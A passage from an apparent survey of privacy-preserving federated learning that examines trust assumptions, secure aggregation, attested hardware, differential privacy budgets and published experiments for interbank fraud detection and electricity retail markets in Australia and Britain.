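Suppose the banks share two secret numbers, 17 and 40, and do their arithmetic modulo 101. Along with the updates, they have the learner add up hidden check values whose total is 17 times the total update, plus 40. If the updates total 49, the check values total 873, which is 65 modulo 101. To pass off 59 as the total update, the learner would have to change the check total to 33. It cannot work this out from 49 and 65, because every possible multiplier is equally likely. Its chance of guessing right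 is 1 in 101. Real systems use much larger numbers. But the check is worthless if even one bank gives the learner the secrets.

*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea, in which owners hide check values inside their updates before encrypting them. Three servers then do the checking, so the owners can go offline as soon as they have sent their updates. This is more useful for phones than for banks, which are online anyway.

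A verified total proves that nobody changed the sum of what the owners sent, but not that the owners sent honest updates. If the banks also check the starting parameters and calculate every step themselves, the learner can no longer choose any of the parameters. For a fraud model with 21 parameters, these calculations would take almost no computing time.

If the banks split each update into shares held by two servers, they have to trust the operators not to pool the shares. Two companies with separate owners, staff and computers are less likely to do this than two departments of a central bank, but a court could order both companies to hand over their shares of the updates.

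Splitting the updates does not by itself stop a server from altering the result. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds protection against malicious servers and owners, including a server that colludes with owners. It takes 25 to 79 per cent longer than Elsa, an earlier system with weaker protection. The banks still need to check the models they receive, because even a correctly computed total can expose bank 1 if the other two have trained on a silenced model.

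**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop the computer's operator from reading or changing it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Before sending anything, a bank can check the signature and compare the program's fingerprint with that of the code it approved. Boenisch and colleagues discuss specialised hardware as a possible defence against a malicious learner. Google has used this approach since 2025 to find new words for its phone keyboard.

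An attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not that the program is free of mistakes or that its results never reveal too much. The banks have to trust the chip maker, the people who reviewed the code, and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips, including, in some cases, keys used to sign attestations.

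Someone with such a key could forge an attestation for a program that is not running in the protected area. This is a serious weakness if the learner keeps the machine in its own building, since the learner is the party the hardware is meant to control. The banks could put the machine in an independent data centre, but they would have to trust the centre's staff.

### Dishonest owners

A learner that sees every update can reject suspicious ones. If three banks reply with 4, 1 and 400, it can question the third bank or leave its reply out. With secure aggregation, the learner sees only the sum, 405, so it can't tell whether one bank sent an extreme value or which bank it was. The masks that hide each bank's update therefore also protect a dishonest bank that wants to spoil the model.

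Jiang and colleagues reduce this conflict by having the two servers check the size of each update without reading it. If the limit is 5, a bank cannot send 400. But the check does not show whether an update came from real records, so a bank whose true update is −2 can still send 5, which raises the average of the three replies from 1 to 3.3.

A tighter limit would leave a dishonest bank less room to cheat, but it might also exclude an honest bank whose customers are unusual. Such a bank may have the most to add to a shared fraud model. Noise makes it even harder to tell the two apart, because an honest bank with few records and a small privacy budget adds so much noise that its replies would often look extreme.

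A dishonest owner may want the other owners' data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studies an owner that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other owners' records, and finds that standard defences may fail or even increase the leakage. In the fraud example, bank 1 could send a huge invented gradient that makes the next model score every payment as clearly legitimate. The learner would pass this model on in good faith, and the other banks' legitimate payments would then contribute nothing to their replies. Bank 1 could calculate the next total from the change in the model and subtract its own update, leaving only the contribution of the other banks' fraudulent payments.

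A size limit would stop such a sudden jump but might not stop a gradual change. If the banks calculate each new model themselves, their result will match the learner's, because the learner has followed the rules. The noise each bank adds to its own replies still protects its records, no matter who manipulated the model.

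## Interbank fraud detection

A bank has records of its own customers' payments, account histories and confirmed fraud, but it sees little of the fraud that targets other kinds of customer. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) gives the example of a retail bank, where fraudsters make many small purchases at petrol stations, and a bank for wealthy clients, where they buy single luxury items online. Each bank's own model may work well on the kind of fraud found in that bank's data and miss the other kind.

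Besides customer records, a bank wants to hide its customer mix, which would help rivals, and its fraud losses, which would interest rivals, supervisors and criminals. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how British fraudsters move to providers with weaker controls when one bank tightens its checks. A leaked list of fraud rates by bank would show them which banks to target next.

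### Who could act as the learner

Wu and colleagues propose a central bank, but a payment network or a commercial vendor could also do the job.

| Candidate | What it already sees | What it could gain by cheating | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Banks' regulatory reports and, if it runs the settlement system, large transfers between banks | Little that it could not demand openly | Government, parliament and auditors |
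| Payment network | The payments it carries for many banks | Fraud labels for its own products | Its owners and, often, central banks |
| Commercial vendor | Whatever its clients send it | Data and models to sell to other clients | Clients, through contracts, and data protection authorities |

A central bank can usually order the banks it supervises to hand over their fraud figures, so it has little reason to break the protocol. The banks have more to fear from what it may do with their updates while following the protocol.

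A payment network already has much of the data. Swift, which carries payment messages for more than 11,500 institutions, sees who pays whom, when and how much, but does not automatically learn which payments were fraudulent. Those labels have commercial value because Swift also sells a service that flags suspicious payments for small and medium-sized institutions (Swift, 2025). The banks have some control over Swift because it is a member-owned cooperative. Central banks, led by the National Bank of Belgium, also oversee it.

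A learner that already knows the payments needs very little information from the updates to find the frauds. Suppose a payment network carried all of a small bank's 30,000 payments and knows every feature in the training data. The bank trains a logistic regression with all parameters starting at zero, so each payment's gradient is its features multiplied by 0.5 if it is legitimate and by −0.5 if it is fraudulent. The network multiplies the bank's average gradient by 30,000 and subtracts the result from half the sum of all the features, which gives the sum of the fraudulent payments' features.

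If there was only one fraud, that sum is the fraudulent payment, and the network can look it up. With two frauds, the network would have to check about 450 million pairs, which a computer can do quickly. With 50, there are far too many combinations to try one by one. Later rounds reveal nothing more about the labels, because the labels affect every reply through the same sum. If the bank added noise, it would make the sum less exact, and secure aggregation would combine it with the other banks' sums.

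A vendor starts with less information, but banks sometimes share a great deal of data with it. In 2004, the marketing and data company Jaywing started a syndicate in which major banks shared data on application fraud, where people apply for accounts or credit under false pretences. Banks in such a scheme trust the vendor with the data itself, which requires much more trust than the honest-but-curious model assumes.

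Encryption reduces how much banks must trust the vendor that coordinates them, but they must still trust it somewhat. In the IBM system that Jayaram and colleagues describe, the vendor must generate good keys, keep the private key secret and follow the protocol. The banks pass an encrypted running total around a ring, and the vendor decrypts only the final sum. However, the first message in the ring contains only the first bank's update, so the vendor could read that update if the second bank forwarded the message to it.

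### What the card-fraud experiment measured

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of payments by European cardholders in September 2013. They gave 30,000 payments to each of three simulated banks and trained a linear fraud classifier for 100 rounds. They report that at ε = 1 the noisy model's training loss was on average "within 90%" of the loss without noise, which presumably means about 10 per cent higher.

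Frauds make up 0.172 per cent of the dataset, so each bank would have had about 52. That is too few to have much effect on the training objective, which is the average loss plus a penalty for large parameters. For example, a model with a bias of −1 and every other parameter set to zero calls every payment legitimate. Its loss is 0 on each legitimate payment and 2 on each fraud, so the frauds add only 0.0034 to the average. The penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, or 0.5, so the total is 0.5034.

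Catching every fraud could reduce this training loss by at most 0.0034, or 0.7 per cent. A gap of 10 per cent is about 15 times larger. If the noiseless model's loss is similar, a model can come within 10 per cent of it without catching any frauds. Wu and colleagues report neither the share of frauds caught nor the number of false alarms, and they measure the loss on the training payments instead of new ones.

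The noise also masks the frauds' effect on any single reply. If no payment's gradient is larger than Ξ, the 52 frauds together contribute at most 0.0017Ξ to a bank's average gradient. The noise on each entry has a scale of 0.0067Ξ, about four times as much, so the frauds' effect can emerge only over many rounds.

Real banks would face two further difficulties that are absent from this dataset. All the payments came from one source, so the three notional banks did not have the different customers that make collaboration attractive. The publishers had also converted most of the features into statistical combinations called principal components to keep the originals confidential. Three real banks would have to agree on such a conversion without pooling their payments. For their loan experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated one from 10,000 loans at the end of the loan dataset.

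### Experiments that measured detection

Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020), in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, used the same card data, which contain 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. They combined cancelling masks with Laplace noise and assumed honest-but-curious parties that may collude. They simulated 100 to 500 participants, each training a logistic regression on 1,000 randomly drawn payments in each of 30 rounds. Such a sample contains 1.7 frauds on average, and more than one in six contain none.

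The evaluation used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy, because a model that labels every payment legitimate is 99.8 per cent accurate on these data. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for that model. With ε at 0.0005 or above, the shared model scored about as well as one trained without protection. With 200 participants, its score was much worse once ε fell below 0.00005. The masks added little time, and a full run would take about 4 seconds with 100 participants and 17 seconds with 500.

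These budgets are thousands of times smaller than the ones Wu and colleagues used, but they overstate the privacy protection. The noise formula assumes that no payment's gradient is longer than 1, yet the model takes in the payment amount unscaled, so a payment of 840 can have a gradient about 840 long. The formula also sets the noise for the average over all participants. If all the others collude, the last participant is protected only by its own noise, and its budget is multiplied by the number of participants. With 100 participants, a stated budget of 0.0005 could therefore be 0.0005 × 840 × 100 = 42 in a single round, which guarantees almost no privacy.

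Panth and Nigam divided the same dataset among ten simulated banks by payment amount, so that each bank saw different frauds. A model shared by the banks caught 91.2 per cent of the frauds in the test data, compared with an average of 68 per cent for models that the banks trained alone. The test data were a fifth of the total and would contain about 98 frauds, so the shared model caught roughly 90 and the separate models an average of roughly 67.

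They do not state how many legitimate payments the model flagged. If it flagged 1 per cent of them, the bank would have to handle almost 570 false alarms to catch those 90 frauds. The banks also added no noise for differential privacy, so the result does not show how well the model would detect fraud with a privacy guarantee.

The design's trust assumptions are also inconsistent. The server is honest but curious and logs every message, yet it is also required to retain nothing after adding up the updates. When a bank drops out, the remaining banks reveal the masks they shared with it. If the missing bank's message then arrives late, even a server that follows every instruction can read its update, because the design lacks the second mask that Bonawitz and colleagues added.

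*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much privacy protection reduces fraud-detection performance. The researchers, from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo, generated 200,000 artificial payments for each of five sites, with fraud rates between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For example, a model that catches 90 per cent of frauds, with one in ten of its alarms false, scores 0.9.

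| Training | Rounds | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 20 | 0.643 |
| All data pooled | 20 | 0.925 |
| Federated, no noise | 20 | 0.903 |
| Federated, no noise | 100 | 0.920 |
| Federated, ε = 50 | 100 | 0.889 |
| Federated, ε = 10 | 100 | 0.879 |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 100 | 0.791 |

Even at a privacy budget of 1, the shared model did much better than the sites did alone. This is more encouraging than Farokhi and colleagues' loan experiment, where joining at that budget was not worthwhile. But the experiment's design gave collaboration a large advantage. The researchers created the frauds from four simple rules, such as a large payment from an account only hours old, and no site's training data included all four kinds, so a model trained at one site was bound to do badly on the kinds it lacked. Frauds at real banks overlap more, and real fraudsters change their methods.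 The budget also protects each payment individually, rather than all of a customer's payments together.

Roth and colleagues assume that all the banks behave honestly. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* suggests what could happen if they do not. In its simulation, 5 of 20 institutions reversed and doubled their updates, and the F1 score fell from 0.722 to 0.030. Discarding the most extreme values before averaging raised it to 0.393, but only to 0.119 when the institutions also added noise. About 30 per cent of the artificial cases were positive, so these scores are a poor guide to fraud detection, where positive cases are far rarer.

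### One payment, two banks

Wu and colleagues assume that no two data owners hold the same record, since the time and amount make each payment unique. But when a customer of bank 1 sends money to a customer of bank 2, both banks record the transfer. A card payment also appears twice if the cardholder's bank and the shop's bank both take part in the training.

The two records may differ, because each bank adds details about its own customer. The assumption could then be true as worded, since it rules out only identical records. The payment still loses protection, because it affects both banks' replies and the learner can combine them. The time and amount also make the two records easier for an attacker to match.

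At most two owners hold each transfer, so κ is 2. Each bank therefore has to halve its budget, and the limit on the model's error can rise up to fourfold. International payments often pass through a third bank. If that bank also takes part, κ is 3 and the limit can rise up to ninefold. Each bank adds noise to its whole reply, so it has to use the smaller budget even if only a few of its payments go to other participants.

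The banks could avoid the extra noise by agreeing that only the payer's bank trains on a transfer. However, the payee's bank may know more about mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money. It might be better for both banks to train on the transfer at half the normal weight. Each reply then reveals half as much about the transfer, so the two together stay within the original budget. This also stops the model from counting transfers twice. Half weighting works only if the banks can tell which of their payments went to or came from another participant.

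### Different facts about the same payment

In practice, each party to a transfer holds different information about it, whereas the banks discussed so far held the same columns for different payments. *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) notes that when a payment crosses between banks or countries, a bank may know little about the other party. The payment network can see the amount and both account numbers, but not whether either account is new or frozen. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) adds that privacy rules on large-scale data matching prevent organisations from linking such data.

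Roth and colleagues' artificial data avoid this problem because each record includes details of both customers, such as the age of their accounts. A real bank would normally have these details only for its own customer.

Zhang, Drew and colleagues (2023), in *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection*, designed a system for data that are split in this way. The payment network holds the transactions and the fraud labels, and the banks hold the account data. Training has three stages:

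1. Each bank trains an autoencoder, a network with one half that compresses account data into a short list of numbers and another that expands the list back into account data. A server averages the banks' autoencoders and returns the result to them.
2. The banks compress their account data with the shared autoencoder.
3. The payment network requests the compressed data for the two accounts in each payment, adds them to its own data and trains a fraud classifier.

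The server also passes the banks' compressed data to the payment network. If the server can read them, it can use the expanding half of the autoencoder to recover approximate account details without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues include encryption among their protections, but it would not help if one company ran both the server and the payment network, because the network has to read the compressed data to train its classifier. Their system adds noise only after the payment network has combined the banks' data with its own, so the noise does not protect the banks from the network.

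Banks and the network keep exchanging data after training, because the network needs account data to judge each new payment. If a bank freezes an account, the compressed data may change, and the network may be able to detect the freeze. A privacy budget that covers 100 training rounds does not cover these later requests, which could number millions a day.

### Trials by banks and payment networks

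The American and British governments used this kind of split in a prize competition for privacy technology. Swift supplied artificial transactions, and BNY Mellon and Deutsche Bank developed artificial banking data, according to *Winners announced in first phase of UK-US privacy-enhancing technologies prize challenges*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) called for both input privacy, which hides the data during the computation, and output privacy, which limits what the results reveal. Many of the systems described so far provide only one of the two. The competition ended in 2023, and TU Delft's *Paving the way for secure and private financial crime detection* (2023) reports that the university's team won second prize with the most effective fraud model.

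Swift has since run its own trials. Its launch announcement named BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, DNB, HSBC, Intesa Sanpaolo and Standard Bank among the participants. In September 2025, Swift reported results from experiments with 13 institutions. A model trained across them on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift does not give the detection rates or the number of false alarms.

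Swift itself managed the central server. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (2024), by Dave and Santhanagopalan, describes a plan to run the server in attested hardware and use secure aggregation. The health-data company Rhino Health would supply the software, and the consultancy Capgemini would manage the installation. Swift had worked on a similar design with Microsoft.

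With these measures, the banks need to trust Swift less than they would an ordinary honest-but-curious learner, at least with the separate updates. However, training starts from a model that Swift has already trained, so Swift chooses the starting parameters. As the €840 example showed, that choice can affect what the updates reveal even if the learner breaks no rule. The banks would need to inspect the model or have someone independent inspect it.

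J.P. Morgan and BNY tested federated fraud detection in Kinexys by J.P. Morgan's *Project AIKYA*. In a later study by Roth and colleagues, the central server and all five sites ran on NVIDIA's cloud. J.P. Morgan says each institution in that study trained on its own data and shared "encrypted insights and updates", but the data were artificial. Roth and colleagues leave secure aggregation for future work, so the encryption probably protected the updates only in transit, and the server could probably read each one.

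Their system also leaked information through its training metrics, which noise on the updates does not protect. Each site sent its metrics to a central monitoring server, which displayed every site's performance during training. In a real project, these metrics could show which bank has unusual frauds or a weak model. The banks would have to account for the metrics in the privacy budget or not share them.

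The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has studied joint detection of money laundering in Project Aurora. The BIS's *2025 Analytics Challenge Q&A* offered entrants data on artificial payments between accounts at many banks and payment companies.

All these projects used artificial data, so no bank risked its customers' records or revealed its real fraud losses. They show that the software works and that banks will cooperate on a test, but not that rival banks would trust the same learner with updates from real payments. Swift said in 2025 that it planned a second phase with real transactions. None of the projects had a national central bank as the learner, the arrangement Wu and colleagues suggest.

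Using real data also raises the question of who may lawfully be the learner. The White House's *U.S. and UK Governments Collaborate on Prize Challenges to Accelerate Development* (2022) cites research by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The research found that regulatory uncertainty was a significant barrier to using privacy technology. The prize competition therefore gave entrants access to financial and data protection regulators.

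The GDPR allows banks to share personal data on legal grounds other than explicit consent, although Panth and Nigam write that it prohibits sharing without such consent. One of these grounds is legitimate interest, and the regulation's preamble includes processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. If the updates count as personal data, a payment network or vendor might be able to rely on this ground, provided that customers' interests do not outweigh its own. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks, so a central bank in the EU would probably need a law that gives it the task of running the training, or a broader task that includes it.

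## Electricity retail markets

In Wu and colleagues' other example, electricity retailers own the data and the market operator is the learner. An important difference between the two examples is that an electricity market operator may already have the records that the retailers are supposed to hide from it.

A retailer buys power on the wholesale market and sells it to homes and businesses at its own tariffs. All the power flows through shared wires, so nobody can tell which power station supplied which customer. A meter records how much each customer uses in each interval of the day. In a process called settlement, the market operator adds up the use of each retailer's customers, multiplies the total by the wholesale price for that interval and charges the retailer.

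In eastern and southern Australia, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) does this in five-minute intervals. It calculates daily what each company owes and settles all trades once a week (AEMO, 2024). It issues a final statement 20 business days after the week ends and revises it after 20 and 30 weeks if the meter data have changed.

Wholesale prices change throughout the day, while many households pay a fixed price. If a household pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses 2 kilowatt-hours on a hot evening when the wholesale price is 80 cents, the retailer pays $1.60 for power that it sells for 60 cents. A retailer that forecasts demand well can buy more of its power in advance at a lower price.

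Retailers could jointly train models to forecast demand, detect theft by people who bypass the meter, and recognise types of customer, such as households with an electric car. Joint training could help with theft because each retailer may have only a few confirmed cases to learn from. But retailers also compete over the same information. A household that uses most of its power at night is cheap to serve, and the first retailer to notice can win it with a lower tariff.

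### What the operator already receives

The companies that read Australian meters send AEMO the energy used at each connection in each interval, according to AEMO's *MSATS Procedures* (2022). AEMO then adds up the figures by retailer, so it also knows which retailer serves each home. AEMO's *Consumer Data Right for Consumers* says that AEMO already holds information about everyone's energy usage. AEMO files this information by service point (a connection to the grid) and does not need customers' names.

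Some older meters record only a running total, so AEMO does not know when those homes used their power, and their retailers cannot tell from the meter either. AEMO spreads the total over the intervals using a standard pattern.

Great Britain is moving to a similar system, in which Elexon runs settlement in half-hour intervals. Ofgem, the energy regulator, decided in *Electricity Retail Market-wide Half-hourly Settlement* (2021) that each meter's half-hourly data should go to the central settlement system unaggregated. Households can opt out, and the system then uses their daily totals. Ofgem had considered two options for stronger privacy and published a consultant's report on them (Ofgem, 2019), but it ruled out both (WiredGov, *Decision for access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement*).

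S&P Global reported that Elexon's chief executive told a 2024 meeting the company would process 500 billion readings a year once the change was complete. About 28.5 million half-hourly meters would produce that many readings. The Association of Meter Operators' *More Than One Million Meters Transferred to Half-Hourly Settlement* gives a forecast of 25.9 million meters, or 80 per cent of the total, by October 2026. Elexon's collection is therefore much newer than AEMO's.

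The table shows how Australia divides the data between the operator and a household's retailer. Its sources, AEMO's *Consumer Data Right (CDR) MSATS Consultation* (2022) and CDR Support's *Energy sector data sets*, describe a scheme that lets consumers share their data with companies they choose.

| Data | Operator | Household's retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in each interval | Yes | Yes |
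| Location and meter details | Yes | Yes |
| Solar panels and batteries | Yes | Not always |
| Retail tariff, discounts and concessions | No | Yes |
| Bills, balances and payments | No | Yes |

The metering clauses in *Indicative changes to the National Electricity Rules* (2025), by Australia's electricity rule-maker, AEMC, treat meter readings as confidential. A retailer may receive them only if it has a financial interest in that meter or its energy, or if the customer agrees. The readings are therefore secret from rival retailers but not from the proposed learner.

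### What retailers can still hide from the operator

Training a demand forecasting model requires past meter readings as inputs and later readings as targets. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), the central learner, has both, so it could train the model without querying the retailers. Adding noise to the retailers' replies would make the model less accurate without hiding any readings from AEMO.

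Some noise might still be necessary to protect households from whoever receives the finished model, including rival retailers. If the operator added that noise itself, the privacy error with 25 retailers would be about a fifth of what it would be if each retailer added its own. For this task, the retailers already trust the operator with confidentiality as well as correctness. They may still prefer joint training for legal reasons, because AEMO collects the readings for settlement and might need new permission to train a model for retailers.

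The honest-but-curious assumption fits better when the training labels come from the retailers' own files. A model that predicts missed payments needs billing records, which the operator does not have. The operator would then be like the payment network in the fraud example, which knew every payment but not which ones were fraudulent.

Suppose a retailer with 30,000 households has recorded one confirmed theft that the operator does not know about. The retailer trains a logistic regression on each household's average use in each of the 48 half-hours of the day. If all parameters start at zero and the retailer adds no noise, the operator can use its own copy of the readings to calculate the 48 averages of the household that stole, and then look up its address.

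Protecting only a household's label takes less noise than protecting its whole record. In logistic regression, if the label changes from 0 to 1 and the readings stay the same, the prediction error changes by 1, so the gradient changes by the size of the features. If the features are never larger than Ξ, the gradient changes by at most Ξ, compared with 2Ξ when the whole record can change. The label therefore needs half as much noise as the whole record for a privacy budget of 1. With that much noise, the whole record has a budget of 2, which is a weaker guarantee against anyone who does not already have the readings.

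Retailers also have business secrets. The operator knows how much power each retailer's customers use and when, but not what the retailer charges them or how many are behind on their bills. A model of missed payments could reveal how many are behind, just as a fraud model reveals a bank's fraud rate, and noise designed to protect single households would not reliably hide it.

An operator can also be asked or allowed to share the data it holds. Under a rule in AEMC's document, Australian energy regulators can request meter readings from AEMO. The rule does not mention model updates, so the retailers would need to agree in advance whether a regulator could see those. In Britain, Ofgem's *Proposal to modify the BSC to define DIP Manager data* allows the manager of the new settlement data platform to share some of its data, for specified purposes, with the bodies that run the industry's rulebooks.

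Australia's data-sharing scheme is a possible model for stricter terms. When a customer asks to share past readings, the current retailer may have to get them from AEMO. According to AEMO, the retailer must then use the readings only to answer that request and delete them afterwards. The honest-but-curious assumption leaves out limits of this kind on use and storage. The scheme's limits bind the retailer, whereas in joint training the retailers would want them to bind the operator.

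In Britain, the public argument is about what households should accept. Elexon's data are due to feed a Smart Data Repository, which will publish half-hourly totals for groups of meters. In April 2026, the energy ministry, DESNZ, and the regulator, Ofgem, began reviewing which data to open up and who should provide access (DESNZ and Ofgem, 2026). In *Smart Data Repository*, Ofgem seeks views on the licence and rule changes needed to set up the repository. *Smart energy data must put consumers first* (Collins-Daniel, 2026) sets out a charity's case for giving consumers a say in how the repository is run. Wu and colleagues' trust assumption covers only the retailers and the learner, not households.

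### One household, several retailers

Wu and colleagues claim that a household buys its power from only one retailer, which is broadly right for Australia at any one time. In its *Submission to AEMC Unlocking CER benefits through flexible trading arrangements*, the consumer advocacy group PIAC opposes keeping the limit of one provider for all of a consumer's electricity use and generation.

The rule-maker, AEMC (2024), made it easier for large customers, such as factories and hospitals, to use several providers at one site. Most of the new rules were due to take effect on 1 November 2026, as AEMO's *2025 flexible trading arrangements* confirms. The rules also let households meter an electric-car charger or a battery separately from the rest of the home. But AEMC decided not to let a second retailer take over that separate meter until it had done more work on consumer protection.

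In Britain, a household with solar panels can buy power from one supplier and sell its surplus to another. Both suppliers then have data about the same home at the same time, and the one buying the surplus can infer something from the exports about how much power the household is using.

When a household switches retailers, its consumption history can end up split among several of them, even if it has only one retailer at a time. In an example from CDR Support, a retailer still holds a customer's billing data a year after his account closed. AEMO's procedures also let a company look up data for a connection with which it has, or once had, a commercial relationship.

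If one household in five switches retailers each year, regardless of whether it switched the year before, 36 per cent of households will switch at least once in two years. Wu and colleagues' κ rule depends on the largest number of retailers that any household has used, even if only one household has used that many.

| Most retailers used by any household (κ) | Each retailer's budget for a total of 1 | Possible increase in the error limit |
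|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 9 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 25 times |

When a household switches retailers, the old retailer has the earlier readings and the new one has the later readings, so the same record is not in both datasets. The κ rule still matters if the retailers want to protect the household as a whole, because both sets of replies reveal something about it.

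Retailers can avoid most of this extra noise by weighting each household's gradient by the share of the year it was their customer. Suppose a household spends eight months with one retailer and four with another. After clipping, the first retailer multiplies the household's gradient by 8/12 and the second by 4/12. If both add enough noise for a full-weight household at a privacy budget of 1, the first retailer's replies use at most two thirds of that budget and the second's at most one third. The total is at most 1, the same limit as for a household that never switched.

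This is easier than the half-weighting that banks could use for transfers, because a retailer needs to know only how long it served the household, not who served it before or afterwards. The weights also cover people who move house, as long as they leave one home when they move into the next. They do not help with the British solar household, because each supplier would count a full year.

Theft detection may involve another kind of data owner, the company that runs the local wires. It can detect when more power enters a street than the meters there record, and it may have readings for the same homes as the retailers. If it joined as a data owner, every household would appear in at least two datasets, so κ would be at least 2 even if no household ever switched retailers.

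### Protecting a household's whole year

A half-hourly meter produces 48 × 365 = 17,520 readings a year, and a meter using Australia's five-minute intervals produces 105,120. If a retailer treats each half-hourly reading as a separate record with a privacy budget of 1, the household's budget for the year is 17,520, which gives it no protection. Even a two-week holiday covers 672 readings, so the guarantee would not stop the learner from working out that the home was empty.

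Treating each reading as a record also greatly understates the noise needed to protect a household. A retailer with 30,000 households has 525.6 million readings. With 100 rounds and a privacy budget of 1 per reading, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a noise scale of 200Ξ divided by 525.6 million, or about 0.0000004Ξ. To give each household a total budget of 1 for the year, the retailer has to cut the budget per reading to 1/17,520. This raises the noise scale to 0.0067Ξ, the same as for a bank with 30,000 payments. The limit on the model's error, which depends on the square of the budget, becomes about 307 million times larger.

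The retailer could instead make one row for each household, for example with its average use in each half-hour of the day. Changing one row then changes everything the dataset contains about that household for the year, so a budget of 1 per row is a budget of 1 per household. The noise scale is again 0.0067 times the largest gradient a row can have. This format suits models of theft or customer type, where each household has one label. However, it loses information about dates, and the yearly averages would barely change if someone bypassed a meter in November.

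Forecasting needs the separate readings, so the retailer can calculate a gradient for each one, average each household's 17,520 gradients, and clip that average at a limit C. One household can then change the retailer's reply by at most 2C/30,000, so the noise scale is 0.0067C.

Clipping each household's average gradient can require much less noise than dividing the budget among the readings, because a household's gradients partly cancel. For example, a forecast that is too high at breakfast may be too low in the evening. If a single reading's gradient can reach 4, but a household's average rarely exceeds 0.5, the retailer can set the clipping limit C at 0.5 and add an eighth of the noise. However, clipping mostly affects households that the model predicts badly all year. These may include homes with new batteries or electric cars, which a retailer most needs to understand.

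### Which retailers would gain

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Farokhi and colleagues tested their methods on electricity data, although both papers mention the energy sector. If household data behaved like the loan data in Farokhi and colleagues' experiment, small retailers would have to accept weak privacy or collaborate with a very large number of rivals.

Large retailers need less help, and by Wu and colleagues' formula they may do better without small ones. If two retailers have a million households each and a budget of 1 per household, adding a third with 1,000 households and the same budget raises the total noise variance by half but barely changes the number of households. The error limit worsens by about 50 per cent.

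To avoid worsening the limit, the newcomer would need about 450,000 households. With 1,000 households, it would need a budget of about 22, which would give its customers almost no protection. Yet a retailer that small probably has the most to gain from a shared model. An operator that must treat all retailers equally might be unable to exclude it, so the large retailers might not take part.
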